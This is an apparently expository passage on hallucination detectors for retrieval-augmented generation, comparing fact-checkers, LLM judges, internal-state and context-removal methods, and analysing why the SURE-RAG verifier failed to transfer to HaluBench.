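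When annotators miss an error, the detector is trained to treat it as supported text. LettuceDetect's recall was 0.78 on RAGTruth's original labels, but Yu and colleagues measured 0.55 on RAGTruth-Enhance and 0.23 on RAGTruth++, the two relabelled versions. Precision stayed above 0.9 on both. This could mean that LettuceDetect learned to miss the same kinds of errors as the annotators. But SelfCheckGPT, which wasn't trained on RAGTruth, had even lower recall, so the added errors may just be harder to find.

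In 2026 Kovács and colleagues introduced a successor that uses a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. The model quotes the unsupported words and assigns each quotation a category, and a program then finds the quoted words in the answer. Its F1 for locating unsupported text was 0.69 across all their sources, or 0.59 if the category also had to be right.

### Small reasoning models

Highlighting doesn't explain why a phrase is unsupported. Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) trained *HalluGuard*, a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons about a claim, gives a verdict and justifies it with evidence from the document.

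Llama 3.3 70B rewrote 86,024 web pages in a range of styles and wrote one claim for each. Half the claims were supported by the page, a quarter contradicted it and a quarter went beyond it. The last two groups formed a single "hallucinated" class.

A large model, Qwen3-32B, and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, then judged every claim and explained their verdicts. Bergeron and colleagues treated the large model's response as the better one and dropped about 3,000 examples in which the large model's verdict didn't match the label. Two other models compared the remaining pairs, and the researchers kept the 75,360 examples for which both preferred the large model's response. They then trained Qwen3-4B to favour the large model's responses over the small model's.

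For Lynx, GPT-4o wrote justifications for labels it had been given. HalluGuard's teacher had to reach each label independently, so the training data should have contained fewer arguments for wrong verdicts. However, the filtering probably also removed many of the hardest claims. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the two models that compared the responses, had also written the claims, so that check wasn't fully independent.

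### Prompted judges

An LLM judge needs no labelled data. Its prompt contains a definition of support, the context, the question and the answer. The model replies with a verdict, sometimes after reasoning. A program can also compute a score from the probabilities the model assigns to next tokens such as "yes" and "no".

An LLM judge's results depend on the prompt, as Valjakka and colleagues found with GPT-5.4, and may also change when a provider updates the model. Vectara tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges on RAGTruth and found nearly the reverse of the precision and recall reported in a published study that used the same prompt. Vectara suspects that model updates caused the difference, but it didn't test this, and it sells a competing detector.

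FaithJudge adds labelled examples to the prompt. Tamber, Bao and colleagues tested it on FaithBench, which has summaries of each article by ten models. To judge one summary, OpenAI's o3-mini received the other nine, along with the spans that annotators had marked, the related source text and the labels. It reached a balanced accuracy (also called macro-recall) of 84.0%, compared with at most 68.8% without the examples. On RAGTruth's question-answering task, the examples raised balanced accuracy less, from 81.6% to 85.4%.

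The FaithBench scores exclude summaries whose worst fault was "benign", meaning that they added information that is true but not in the source. Tamber and colleagues tested these summaries separately, and FaithJudge passed 50 of 84, although a strict support test would fail all of them. FaithJudge might therefore well pass Answer D.

### Checking one claim at a time

Yu and colleagues' detector, RT4CHART, uses GPT-4o mini to check each claim in an answer. Without seeing the context, the model first splits each sentence into claims that can be understood on their own. It then compares every claim with overlapping chunks of the context, each normally 25 sentences long, and labels the claim "entailed", "contradicted" or "baseless" for each chunk. The claim's provisional overall label is "contradicted" if any chunk contradicts it. Otherwise, the label is "entailed" if at least one chunk supports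 the claim.

Next, the model rereads the full context and gives each claim a final label, using the provisional one only as a hint about where to look. It must quote the evidence for any claim it labels entailed or contradicted. The answer fails if any claim is contradicted or baseless.

In Yu and colleagues' example, a company's documents contain four relevant statements:

- Only the free-trial plan is eligible for an extension.
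- Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity.
- The free trial lasts 14 days.
- Eligible users may request one extension of seven days.

The example uses chunks of only two sentences.

| Claim in the answer | Label from separate chunks | Label from the full context |
|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Verification is not required | Contradicted | Contradicted |
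| The free trial lasts 14 days | Entailed | Entailed |
| Verified new users can extend the trial once, by seven days | Baseless | Entailed |
| The trial includes priority email support | Baseless | Baseless |

The claim about the extension depends on three of the statements, and no single chunk contains all three. Rereading the full context corrects the label. On RAGTruth++, rereading raised recall from 0.66 to 0.72 with almost no loss of precision, but it made no difference to F1 on RAGTruth-Enhance.

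Yu and colleagues credit most of RT4CHART's performance to checking claims against chunks. Their results support this for locating errors. On RAGTruth++, GPT-4o mini with a single prompt located unsupported words with an F1 of 0.08, compared with 0.40 for the full method. For whole answers, however, the single prompt had an F1 of 0.73, only 0.05 below the full method, so most of RT4CHART's lead over HHEM came from using a capable language model.

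RT4CHART's three labels are less reliable than its overall verdict. On RAGTruth-Enhance, it identified contradictions as such in only 41% of the answers that contained them. It can also miss changes in certainty, such as when an answer turns "may" into "is".

Splitting an answer into claims doesn't help every model. Tamber and colleagues compared checking separate claims with checking whole summaries, using four sets of summaries. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 68% balanced accuracy with separate claims and 59% at best with whole summaries. GPT-4o did worse with separate claims, averaging 73% compared with up to 77% for whole summaries. The prompts also differed, so splitting may not account for all of the change.

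### Detectors that read a model's internal state

Some detectors examine a language model's internal activity as it processes the answer. Lookback Lens uses attention, the weights that determine how strongly earlier tokens influence the next one, and flags text that draws little on the context. ReDeEP examines the components that copy from the context and those that supply knowledge from training. An answer is more suspicious if it relies heavily on knowledge from training.

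*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGLens, a detector that learns from labels for whole answers. A language model processes the question, passages and answer, and RAGLens records the activations in one layer at each answer token. A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, converts these activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any token. Many of the features correspond to recognisable concepts.

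If *z*ₜ,ₖ is the strength of feature *k* at token *t*, RAGLens keeps its highest value in the answer:

*z̄*ₖ = maxₜ *z*ₜ,ₖ

It then selects the features that carry the most information about the labels and estimates the probability *P* that the answer is hallucinated:

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = β₀ + Σₖ *f*ₖ(*z̄*ₖ)

Here β₀ is a constant and each *f*ₖ is a curve learned from the labelled answers. Because the contributions are added, a user can see which features raised the risk and at which tokens they were active.

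Xiong and colleagues tested RAGLens and ReDeEP on the same RAGTruth answers. RAGLens had an AUROC of 0.84 on answers from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, compared with 0.75 for ReDeEP. On answers from the 13-billion-parameter version, RAGLens scored 0.90 and ReDeEP 0.82. Both methods need access to a model's internal activations, which commercial providers don't normally offer. RAGLens can use one open model to check text from another, but each model used for checking needs its own autoencoder and trained detector.

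### Removing the context

Another way to test whether an answer depends on the retrieved passages is to compare its probability with and without them. A language model can assign a probability to each token of any existing text, so the scoring model need not be the one that wrote the answer. A sentence based on the passages should become less probable when they are removed, while the probability of an invented sentence should change little.

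Bouke evaluated this method in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*. For a sentence *y* with |*y*| tokens, a question *q* and a context *c*, the log-likelihood gap is

gap(*y*) = (1/|*y*|) Σₜ [log *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₍₍<ₜ₎₎, *q*, *c*) − log *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₍₍<ₜ₎₎, *q*)]

where *y*₍₍<ₜ₎₎ is the answer text before token *t*. A low gap is suspicious. The method needs two passes through the model and no training, only a threshold.

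Here is an invented calculation for "It opened in March 1890", treating each word as one token and using natural logarithms.

| Token | Probability with the passages | Probability without them | Difference in logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| opened | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| in | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| March | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.08 |
| 1890 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.89 |

The differences add up to 4.97, so the gap is 4.97/5 = 0.99. Suppose the next sentence is "Queen Victoria opened it". Its tokens have probabilities of 0.04, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.70 with the passages and 0.05, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.70 without them, so its gap is −0.01. At a threshold of 0.5, the method passes the first sentence and flags the second.

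The average gap over all nine tokens is 0.55, so the answer as a whole would pass. Scoring sentences separately also helped on RAGTruth, where the AUROC for identifying unsupported sentences was 0.745 using each sentence's own gap and 0.690 using the gap of the whole answer.

The gap measures how much a sentence depends on the passages, which isn't quite the same as whether they support it. The method can therefore fail if the scoring model already knows the fact. If the model gave "March" a probability of 0.60 and "1890" a probability of 0.85 without the passages, the gap for the first sentence would fall to 0.07, and the method would flag the sentence even though the passages support it. The method can also miss an unsupported sentence that fits the topic so well that the passages make it more probable.

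Bouke compared several detectors on the same sentences and contexts, using separate source documents for tuning and testing. The table gives sentence-level AUROC. TofuEval contains meeting summaries, and this sample of RAGBench contains short answers to questions. The last column gives estimated compute per sentence on RAGTruth, where available, in billions of arithmetic operations.

| Detector | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench | Compute |
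|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, 1.5-billion-parameter scorer | 0.717 | – | – | 429 |
| Gap, 14-billion-parameter scorer | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 | – |
| Trained classifier using the gap and other features | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 | 17,897 |
| Natural language inference | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 | – |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 | – |
| MiniCheck, full context | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 | 717 |
| LLM judge, 14 billion parameters | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 | 20,376 |

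Across six scoring models, the gap had an AUROC of 0.717 to 0.745 on RAGTruth. With the smallest scorer, it used about one forty-seventh of the judge's compute. But MiniCheck was considerably more accurate and used only about 1.7 times as much compute as that scorer, so saving compute is a weak reason on its own to prefer the gap. The gap's main advantage is that it needs no trained fact-checker. Adding the context-removal features to the judge or to full-context MiniCheck didn't improve either one on RAGTruth.

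On RAGTruth, MiniCheck's AUROC rose from 0.792 with separate chunks to 0.831 with the full context, and AlignScore's rose from 0.765 to 0.791. These gains are consistent with some evidence being spread across chunks.

Bouke attributes the weak results on RAGBench to questions that the scorer can answer from memory. This can't be the whole explanation, because MiniCheck and AlignScore don't use the gap and also did much worse there. The test truncated the text in 23% of the RAGBench cases, and GPT-4 produced the labels, so missing evidence or wrong labels may have contributed.

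The method can also suggest which passage a sentence relies on, using extra passes that remove one chunk at a time. Three annotators checked its suggestions for 120 supported sentences and found that the suggested passage fully supported the sentence in 58% of cases and at least partly supported it in 82.5%.

### Cost, access and output

The compute figures in this table come from Bouke's comparison. The other costs come from separate studies and are only a rough guide.

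| Family and example | Access needed | What it learns from labels | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker (MiniCheck) | Text only | Whether a document supports a claim, mostly from generated examples | Score per sentence | 717 billion operations per sentence |
| Token classifier (LettuceDetect) | Text only | Which words annotators marked | Unsupported words | 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor |
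| Reasoning model (HalluGuard) | Text only | Verdicts and justifications written by other models | Verdict and justification | A 4-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning |
| LLM judge | Text only | Nothing, unless the prompt includes examples | Verdict, score or explanation | 20,376 billion operations per sentence with 14 billion parameters |
| Claim-by-claim checking (RT4CHART) | Text only | Nothing | Label and any evidence for each claim | About one cent per answer |
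| Internal-state detector (RAGLens) | A model's activations and an autoencoder for it | Which features accompany hallucinated answers | Score and suspicious tokens | One pass through the model, plus a small classifier |
| Context removal (the gap) | Token probabilities from any suitable model | Only a threshold | Score per sentence | 429 billion operations per sentence with the smallest scorer |

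### Scores on RAGTruth

Kovács and colleagues collected unsafe-F1 scores for whole answers on RAGTruth's test set, using its original labels. Some scores come from their own tests and others from earlier papers. The baseline flags every answer, so its score follows from the 35% of test answers that are hallucinated.

| Detector | Trained on RAGTruth? | Unsafe-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | No | 0.52 |
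| GPT-4 with a prompt | No | 0.63 |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.79 |
| LettuceDetect, large version | Yes | 0.79 |
| LettuceDetect's 2-billion-parameter successor | Yes | 0.82 |
| RAG-HAT, 8 billion parameters | Yes | 0.84 |

RAG-HAT is a fine-tuned Llama 3 model that describes the hallucinations it finds. The trained detectors clearly beat GPT-4, but the GPT-4 result dates from 2024, so the table doesn't show that they would beat a current judge.

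The overall scores also combine very different tasks. The large version of LettuceDetect scored 0.89 on descriptions of businesses, 0.70 on question answering and 0.60 on summaries. On the business descriptions, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.78 with 100% recall and 64% precision, which suggests that it flagged nearly all of them. LettuceDetect's 0.89 is therefore a modest improvement on flagging everything, while its 0.70 on question answering is far above the 0.30 that flagging every answer would score.

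HalluGuard's results are balanced accuracies on document-claim pairs, so they don't belong in the same table. On the RAGTruth part of LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 human-labelled datasets, Bergeron and colleagues (2026) report 84.4% for HalluGuard and 84.0% for a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. HalluGuard's fine-tuning data didn't include RAGTruth. According to the 2025 version of the paper, Qwen3-4B scored 83.7% on the same part before fine-tuning.

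## What happened when a verifier trained on evidence sufficiency was scored on HaluBench?

LettuceDetect and RAG-HAT got their high scores on RAGTruth after training on the same dataset. In May 2026, Qiu and colleagues tried a harder test. They trained a verifier, SURE-RAG, to judge whether a set of passages contains enough evidence for an answer, then scored it on HaluBench without further tuning. SURE-RAG had clearly beaten GPT-4o on the data its developers built, but on HaluBench it did far worse than GPT-4o and almost certainly worse than a program that flags every answer.

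### The task

SURE-RAG takes a question, an answer and the retrieved passages, and returns one of three labels. Older fact-checking datasets use similar ones.

- SUPPORTED: the passages entail the central factual content of the answer.
- REFUTED: the passages contradict at least one central claim.
- INSUFFICIENT: every other case, such as a missing step, a passage on the right topic that lacks the needed fact, or passages that conflict with each other.

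Only SUPPORTED counts as safe. With either of the other labels, the system declines to answer.

For the question "When did the bridge designed by Fowler and Baker open?" and the answer "1890", Passage 2 identifies the bridge and Passage 1 gives the date, so neither passage is sufficient alone.

### Combining signals from several passages

DeBERTa-v3-base, a small language model, reads the question, the answer and one passage at a time. It estimates the probabilities that the passage supports the answer, refutes it or is neutral, which add up to 1. SURE-RAG can also divide a long answer into claims and check each one, but the main experiments treat each short answer as a single claim.

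SURE-RAG then summarises the probabilities in four groups of features:

- coverage, which measures whether the central claims have support
- relation strength, which consists of the highest support, the highest refutation and the mean neutral probability
- uncertainty, which includes disagreement between passages and conflict between support and refutation
- retrieval, an optional measure of how confident the search program was in the passages.

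A logistic regression turns these features into a probability for each label. Qiu and colleagues compared it with simpler "pooling" rules, which take the highest or the average probability across passages. The following invented example, in which no passage refutes the answer, shows why the highest probability isn't enough.

| | Passages 1 and 2, three irrelevant ones | Passage 1, four irrelevant ones |
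|---|---|---|
| Support from each passage | 0.90, 0.90, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Highest support | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mean neutral | 0.61 | 0.78 |

The highest support is the same whether or not the evidence is complete, but the mean neutral probability differs, so the regression can in effect learn how many passages should be relevant. "Support" for a single passage therefore means that the passage supplies part of the evidence, not that it proves the answer.

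To decide whether to answer, SURE-RAG subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

*s* = *P*(SUPPORTED) − β*u*

Here *u* combines several measures of uncertainty, and β is their weight. The system answers only if SUPPORTED is the most probable label and *s* reaches a threshold. Qiu and colleagues chose β and the threshold using a separate development set.

### Building HotpotQA-RAG v3

The researchers first adapted SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, by removing or replacing evidence. The adapted dataset was too easy to solve with shortcuts. A program that measured only word overlap scored 41% higher than SURE-RAG, and one that read the evidence but not the claim scored 29% higher.

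Their main dataset, HotpotQA-RAG v3, is built from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. The v3 dataset has 4,026 examples based on 900 questions, with all versions of a question in the same split. The table shows the Forth Bridge question under each of the dataset's five conditions.

| Condition | Passages | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full evidence | Passages 1 and 2, plus irrelevant ones | 1890 | SUPPORTED |
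| Partial evidence | Passage 1, plus irrelevant ones | 1890 | INSUFFICIENT |
| Hard-insufficient evidence | Text about the bridge and its designers, without the opening date | 1890 | INSUFFICIENT |
| Irrelevant evidence | Only irrelevant passages | 1890 | INSUFFICIENT |
| Natural refutation | Passages 1 and 2 | 1910 | REFUTED |

Qiu and colleagues made the refuted examples by swapping a name, number or date in the answer, or by changing yes to no. They banned answers such as "not 1890", which a verifier could recognise from the wording alone. GPT-4o checked 300 of these examples and confirmed that the evidence contradicted the new answer in 260.

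The examples yield 20,130 pairs of an answer and a passage, an average of exactly five passages per example. Of these, 3,292 are labeled "support", 2,202 "refute" and 14,636 "neutral". The labels come from how the researchers built each example, not from people reading the pairs.

### Results on the original data

On 438 matched examples, SURE-RAG had a macro-F1 of 0.8951 and GPT-4o had 0.7284. GPT-4o received the same inputs and was told to use only the evidence, but it had to return a label without writing out any reasoning. The table lists these scores with those of the other verifiers.

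| Verifier | Macro-F1 | F1, SUPPORTED | F1, REFUTED | F1, INSUFFICIENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSUFFICIENT every time | 0.185 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.555 |
| Max-pooling | 0.595 | 0.320 | 0.793 | 0.672 |
| Word overlap only | 0.610 | 0.639 | 0.510 | 0.513 |
| Mean-pooling | 0.652 | 0.544 | 0.731 | 0.680 |
| GPT-4o | 0.728 | – | – | – |
| SURE-RAG without retrieval scores | 0.837 | – | – | – |
| DeBERTa reading all passages together | 0.889 | 0.850 | 0.944 | 0.873 |
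| SURE-RAG | 0.895 | 0.847 | 0.951 | 0.888 |
| SURE-RAG, calibrated | 0.908 | 0.866 | 0.957 | 0.899 |

The pooling rules are weak baselines, since word overlap alone does about as well. A DeBERTa model that processes all the passages together nearly matches SURE-RAG, although its output is harder to inspect.

The retrieval scores are a bigger concern. In HotpotQA-RAG v3 they come from how the dataset was built, so they may reveal the type of each example. Without them, SURE-RAG's macro-F1 falls to 0.837. Replacing them with scores from BM25, a standard keyword search method, gives 0.835, so realistic scores don't recover the lost performance. A version of SURE-RAG limited to pooled probabilities reaches 0.838, which suggests that the other features add nothing once the artificial scores are gone. About 0.84 is therefore a fairer estimate of SURE-RAG's ability. At that level, SURE-RAG still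 beats GPT-4o by about 11 points but no longer matches the model that reads everything together.

Qiu and colleagues also checked whether SURE-RAG responds to the evidence. They compared the probability it assigned to SUPPORTED for the full-evidence version of an example with the probability it assigned for the other versions.

| Compared with full evidence | Mean drop in *P*(SUPPORTED) | Probability fell |
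|---|---|---|
| Partial | 0.42 | 100% |
| Hard-insufficient | 0.77 | 100% |
| Irrelevant | 0.80 | 100% |
| Refuting | 0.74 | 96.8% |

The drop was smallest for partial evidence, as one would expect, and SURE-RAG still got every comparison right. The artificial retrieval scores in this test may have helped, if SURE-RAG had access to them.

SURE-RAG's probabilities were also well calibrated on the safe/unsafe decision, with an expected calibration error of 0.030 before an adjustment on the development set and 0.020 afterwards. When it answered only the 30% of questions with the highest scores, 16.4% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 25.9% for mean-pooling. The adjustment didn't lower SURE-RAG's 16.4% rate.

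At 70% coverage, more than half the accepted answers were unsafe under every method, and Qiu and colleagues conclude that SURE-RAG doesn't control risk at high coverage. But the published risks imply that only about a third of the test examples are supported, so even a perfect ranking would have a risk of about 0.53 at 70% coverage, close to SURE-RAG's 0.55.

### The reversal on HaluBench

HaluBench has only two labels, so Qiu and colleagues treated PASS as safe and FAIL as unsafe, and merged REFUTED and INSUFFICIENT into the unsafe class. They didn't tune any threshold on HaluBench's test labels. GPT-4o scored an unsafe-F1 of 0.7389, compared with 0.4863 for the best pooling rule and 0.3343 for SURE-RAG.

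They don't report how many HaluBench answers they used or how many were hallucinated. GPT-4o correctly judged 291 answers that SURE-RAG got wrong, and SURE-RAG correctly judged 113 that GPT-4o got wrong, so the sample had at least 404. If 48% of the sample was hallucinated, as in the full benchmark, and SURE-RAG's flags were no worse than random, the F1 scores imply that GPT-4o's accuracy was roughly 4 to 29 percentage points higher. Since GPT-4o judged 178 more answers correctly (291 minus 113), the sample would have had about 600 to 4,000 answers. The 178-answer difference is much too large to be due to chance.

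The next table uses the same 48% share. The last column shows how rare hallucinated answers would have to be for each verifier to beat flagging every answer.

| Verifier | Unsafe-F1 | Beats flagging everything if the hallucinated share is below |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 59% |
| Flag everything | 0.65 | – |
| Coin flip | 0.49 | – |
| Best pooling rule | 0.49 | 32% |
| SURE-RAG | 0.33 | 20% |

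RAGTruth is the only part of HaluBench where fewer than 20% of the answers are hallucinated. Unless most of the sample came from RAGTruth, SURE-RAG did worse than flagging every answer, the best pooling rule did no better than a coin flip, and only GPT-4o had a useful score.

SURE-RAG's low score probably means it passed too many answers. If its flags were at least as accurate as random ones, it caught only 20% to 26% of the hallucinations. In that case, the 113 answers that only SURE-RAG got right are weak evidence of special skill. Many may be supported answers that GPT-4o wrongly flagged, which a program that always answers PASS would also get right.

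### Different metrics and an old judge

The scores of 0.8951 and 0.3343 aren't directly comparable, because the first is a three-class macro-F1 and the second is an unsafe-F1. SURE-RAG's F1 on SUPPORTED answers and the share of those answers in the test set imply an unsafe-F1 of about 0.90 to 0.94 on HotpotQA-RAG v3, where flagging every answer would score about 0.80. SURE-RAG therefore did far worse on HaluBench even when both results are measured by unsafe-F1.

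GPT-4o's score can't be converted in the same way. A judge that separated safe from unsafe answers perfectly, but often confused REFUTED with INSUFFICIENT, could also have a macro-F1 of 0.73. GPT-4o probably made some safe/unsafe errors too, but their number is unknown. Qiu and colleagues therefore haven't shown that the ranking reverses when both datasets use the same metric.

GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so it was two years old at the time of the study. Newer judges do better on HaluBench. In tests by Liu, Yang and colleagues, o4-mini averaged a macro-F1 of 0.83 over the six sources, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4.1.

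Qiu and colleagues probably understated GPT-4o's performance too. At a 48% hallucination rate, an unsafe-F1 of 0.74 means an accuracy of at most 80%, whereas GPT-4o was right about 87% of HaluBench's items in the tests by Ravi and colleagues. One likely reason is that Qiu and colleagues banned written reasoning, while the Lynx prompt, which *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) reproduces, ends with "Show your reasoning." A current judge that reasons before answering would probably beat SURE-RAG by more on HaluBench, and might also beat it on SURE-RAG's own data.

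### From three labels to PASS or FAIL

SURE-RAG's classes don't match HaluBench's labels exactly, so merging REFUTED and INSUFFICIENT may cause problems, even though a system shouldn't give the answer in either case. The table shows the labels for several kinds of answer if a verifier applied SURE-RAG's definitions perfectly.

| Answer | SURE-RAG's class | Read as | HaluBench's label | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
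| Follows entirely from the context | SUPPORTED | PASS | PASS | Yes |
| Central claim follows, but a side detail is absent | Probably SUPPORTED | PASS | FAIL | No |
| Follows from the context, but misleading or too vague as a reply | Probably SUPPORTED | PASS | FAIL, if a model wrote it as a hallucination | No |
| Central claim contradicted | REFUTED | FAIL | FAIL | Yes |
| Central claim absent | INSUFFICIENT | FAIL | FAIL | Yes |
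| Correct reference answer, but the context lacks part of the evidence | INSUFFICIENT | FAIL | PASS | No |
| Says that the passages don't answer the question | Probably INSUFFICIENT | FAIL | Usually PASS in the RAGTruth part | No |

The word "central" causes one of these mismatches. A verifier could reasonably call Answer D SUPPORTED because the Prince of Wales isn't central to the question, but HaluBench's rule against new information makes it a FAIL.

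The mismatches over vague answers and incomplete contexts arise because most HaluBench labels depend on where an answer came from, while SURE-RAG was trained to flag incomplete evidence.

### Testing the explanations

Qiu and colleagues suggest four reasons for the reversal: domain shift, longer answers, mismatched labels and the absence of controlled evidence conditions. They conclude that checking sufficiency and detecting natural hallucinations are "distinct problems".

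Domain shift can't be the whole explanation for SURE-RAG's low score on HaluBench. Financial filings and medical papers differ greatly from Wikipedia, but they make up a minority of the benchmark. Two thirds of its items come from HaluEval's question-answering part, which uses HotpotQA, according to *aiXamine* (2025). SURE-RAG's training data also came from HotpotQA. If the sample had HaluBench's usual proportions, a verifier that got every HaluEval item right and every other item wrong would still have an unsafe-F1 of 0.67, so SURE-RAG must have done badly on the HaluEval part too.

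That part isn't especially hard. In *RAGScope*, Liu, Chen and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.894 using only the share of an answer's words that were missing from the context.

Some HaluBench answers are longer than HotpotQA's, which are usually a name, a date or a few words. But many are just as short, and more than a third have fewer than three tokens, according to *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*. *Token-Guard* (2026) describes PubMedQA's answers as long-form, and RAGTruth's are also long, but the two together supply only 13% of HaluBench.

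Answer length could still matter for the HaluEval items if the verifier had learned to judge names and dates and then had to judge whole sentences. Qiu and colleagues don't break down scores by length, so their results can't confirm this or rule it out.

**Mismatched labels.** The mismatches in the table seem too small to explain the result. SURE-RAG's main problem was probably missed hallucinations, so the relevant cases are answers that would pass under its definitions but are labelled as failures in HaluBench. If a quarter of HaluEval's hallucinated answers were vague but supported, a generous guess based on one of the four patterns in ChatGPT's instructions, a perfect sufficiency verifier that passed them all would still have an unsafe-F1 of 0.90 on HaluBench.

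GPT-4o was also scored against the same labels. A mismatch between a verifier's criteria and those labels could explain why one verifier's score fell more than the other's only if the two verifiers used different criteria, for example because GPT-4o's prompt included HaluBench's rules.

HaluBench has no controlled evidence conditions, unlike HotpotQA-RAG v3, where three of the five conditions keep the answer and remove evidence. HaluBench mostly keeps the evidence and changes the answer, so it rarely tests SURE-RAG's ability to notice missing passages.

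However, the refuted answers closely resemble HaluBench's edited answers, and SURE-RAG had its highest F1 on the refuted class. Nearly all of HaluBench's hallucinations, including those from *HaluEval*, were produced deliberately, although Qiu and colleagues call them "natural".

One possible reason SURE-RAG failed on the errors written by GPT-4o and ChatGPT is that its training errors were cruder. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that swapping names can produce the wrong type of answer, such as a place where the question asks for a person. A verifier can flag such an answer without comparing it with the evidence. GPT-4o and ChatGPT were told to write plausible errors, which wouldn't contain that clue.

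### Causes that Qiu and colleagues don't list

The number of passages may matter more than any of these. A HaluBench item has a single passage, while HotpotQA-RAG v3 averages five per example. In the invented calculation above, complete evidence gave a mean neutral probability of 0.61. A single passage with a support probability of 0.90 would give a mean neutral probability of 0.10. That would look stronger than the evidence the regression was trained on, even if the passage contained only part of what the answer needed. SURE-RAG would then tend to pass too many answers, as it seems to have done. This would not apply if Qiu and colleagues split each passage into chunks, but they don't say whether they did.

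HaluBench's fields also don't include a retrieval score, so SURE-RAG must have run without the information that added about six points to its macro-F1, or with a substitute for it.

The model's small size is another possible cause. In Liu, Yang and colleagues' tests, FactCG, a fact-checker based on a larger version of DeBERTa, had a macro-F1 of 0.42 on FinanceBench and 0.49 on DROP. Questions from those two sources often require calculation or counting, so a small model may do badly on them whatever it learned about sufficiency.

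SURE-RAG and the pooling rules use the same DeBERTa verifier for individual passages, so the difference between 0.33 and 0.49 must come from how they combine its outputs and reach a decision. Combining evidence more elaborately helped on HotpotQA-RAG v3 and hurt on HaluBench, at least at the thresholds used. The datasets differ in several ways at once, so the comparison can't separate the four proposed explanations. It shows that this verifier failed to transfer, but doesn't establish that sufficiency and hallucination are distinct problems.

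Further experiments could test the causes one at a time.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain shift | Score each HaluBench source separately | SURE-RAG does much better on HaluEval than on finance and medicine |
| Longer answers | Rewrite HotpotQA-RAG v3's short answers as full sentences | Its score drops although the claims are the same |
| Mismatched labels | Have people give HaluBench answers SURE-RAG's three labels | Its score rises sharply on the new labels |
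| No controlled evidence conditions | Remove needed evidence from HaluBench items and relabel them | It beats GPT-4o on the altered items |
| Single passages | Pair HaluEval's answers with five passages from HotpotQA | It catches many more of the same wrong answers |
| Cruder training errors | Replace the swapped names and dates with plausible errors written by a model | Its F1 on REFUTED answers drops |
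| Wrong threshold | Calculate AUROC on HaluBench | AUROC is well above 0.5 despite the low F1 |

Qiu and colleagues report no HaluBench score for the DeBERTa model that reads all passages together, so testing it would also help. If it failed too, the training data or model size would be a more likely cause than SURE-RAG's way of combining passages. The AUROC and the scores by source could be calculated from the predictions Qiu and colleagues plan to release, without running the verifier again.

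## How well do detectors carry over from one dataset to another?

SURE-RAG did badly on HaluBench, but its two datasets differed in too many ways to tell why. In other, more controlled studies, some detectors kept nearly all of their accuracy on new data, others did no better than guessing, and a few ranked unsupported answers as safer than supported ones.

### Training on five sources and testing on the sixth

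In *RAGScope*, Liu and colleagues tested a detector that uses no language model. It calculates about ten features of an answer, including its length, the share of its words and numbers that appear in the context, the longest run of words that the context supports, and its overlap with the question. A logistic regression combines these features into a risk score.

The detector had an AUROC of 0.879 when its training and test data both mixed all six of HaluBench's sources. Liu and colleagues then trained it on five sources at a time and tested it on the sixth. The average AUROC was 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. For comparison, they also scored each answer by the share of its words missing from the context, which requires no training.

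| Held-out source | Untrained score | Detector trained on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.894 | 0.492 |
| COVID-QA | 0.731 | 0.594 |
| RAGTruth | 0.702 | 0.218 |
| PubMedQA | 0.540 | 0.487 |
| DROP | 0.509 | 0.509 |
| FinanceBench | 0.487 | 0.494 |
| Average | 0.644 | 0.466 |

On the last three sources, neither method does much better than guessing. Changing a figure or name in an answer hardly affects how many words it shares with its context. On the first three sources, the untrained score works, and training made the results much worse.

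The fall from 0.879 to 0.466 overstates how much performance is lost in moving between datasets, because the two figures were calculated differently. The first comes from ranking all 14,900 answers together, two thirds of them from HaluEval, while the second is an unweighted average of six separate results. The untrained score, which can't be affected by a change of training data, also fell from 0.761 to 0.644 when Liu and colleagues switched from the first calculation to the second.

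A classifier can get most of RAGScope's mixed-source score of 0.879 without using the context. In HaluEval, correct answers are mostly short names and hallucinated ones are mostly long sentences. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, found that answer length alone separates the two with an AUROC of 0.970. On a test set drawn from all of HaluBench, a classifier given only the words of the answer reached 0.842.

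A better reference point is the same detector trained only on labelled answers from the target source.

| Training data | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The other five sources | 0.466 |
| None (untrained score) | 0.644 |
| 25 answers from the target source | 0.639 |
| 50 answers from the target source | 0.665 |
| 100 answers from the target source | 0.675 |
| 200 answers from the target source | 0.685 |

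A detector trained on thousands of labels from the other five sources scored about 0.22 lower than one trained on 200 labels from the source being tested. Even 25 labels from the tested source gave a much higher score than those thousands, but that score only matched the untrained one, and training on 200 labels beat it by just 0.04.

Small samples may do worse than this in practice. Liu and colleagues drew each sample to have the same share of hallucinated answers as the source. A sample of 25 from RAGTruth therefore contains four or five hallucinations, while a random one could easily contain only one or two.

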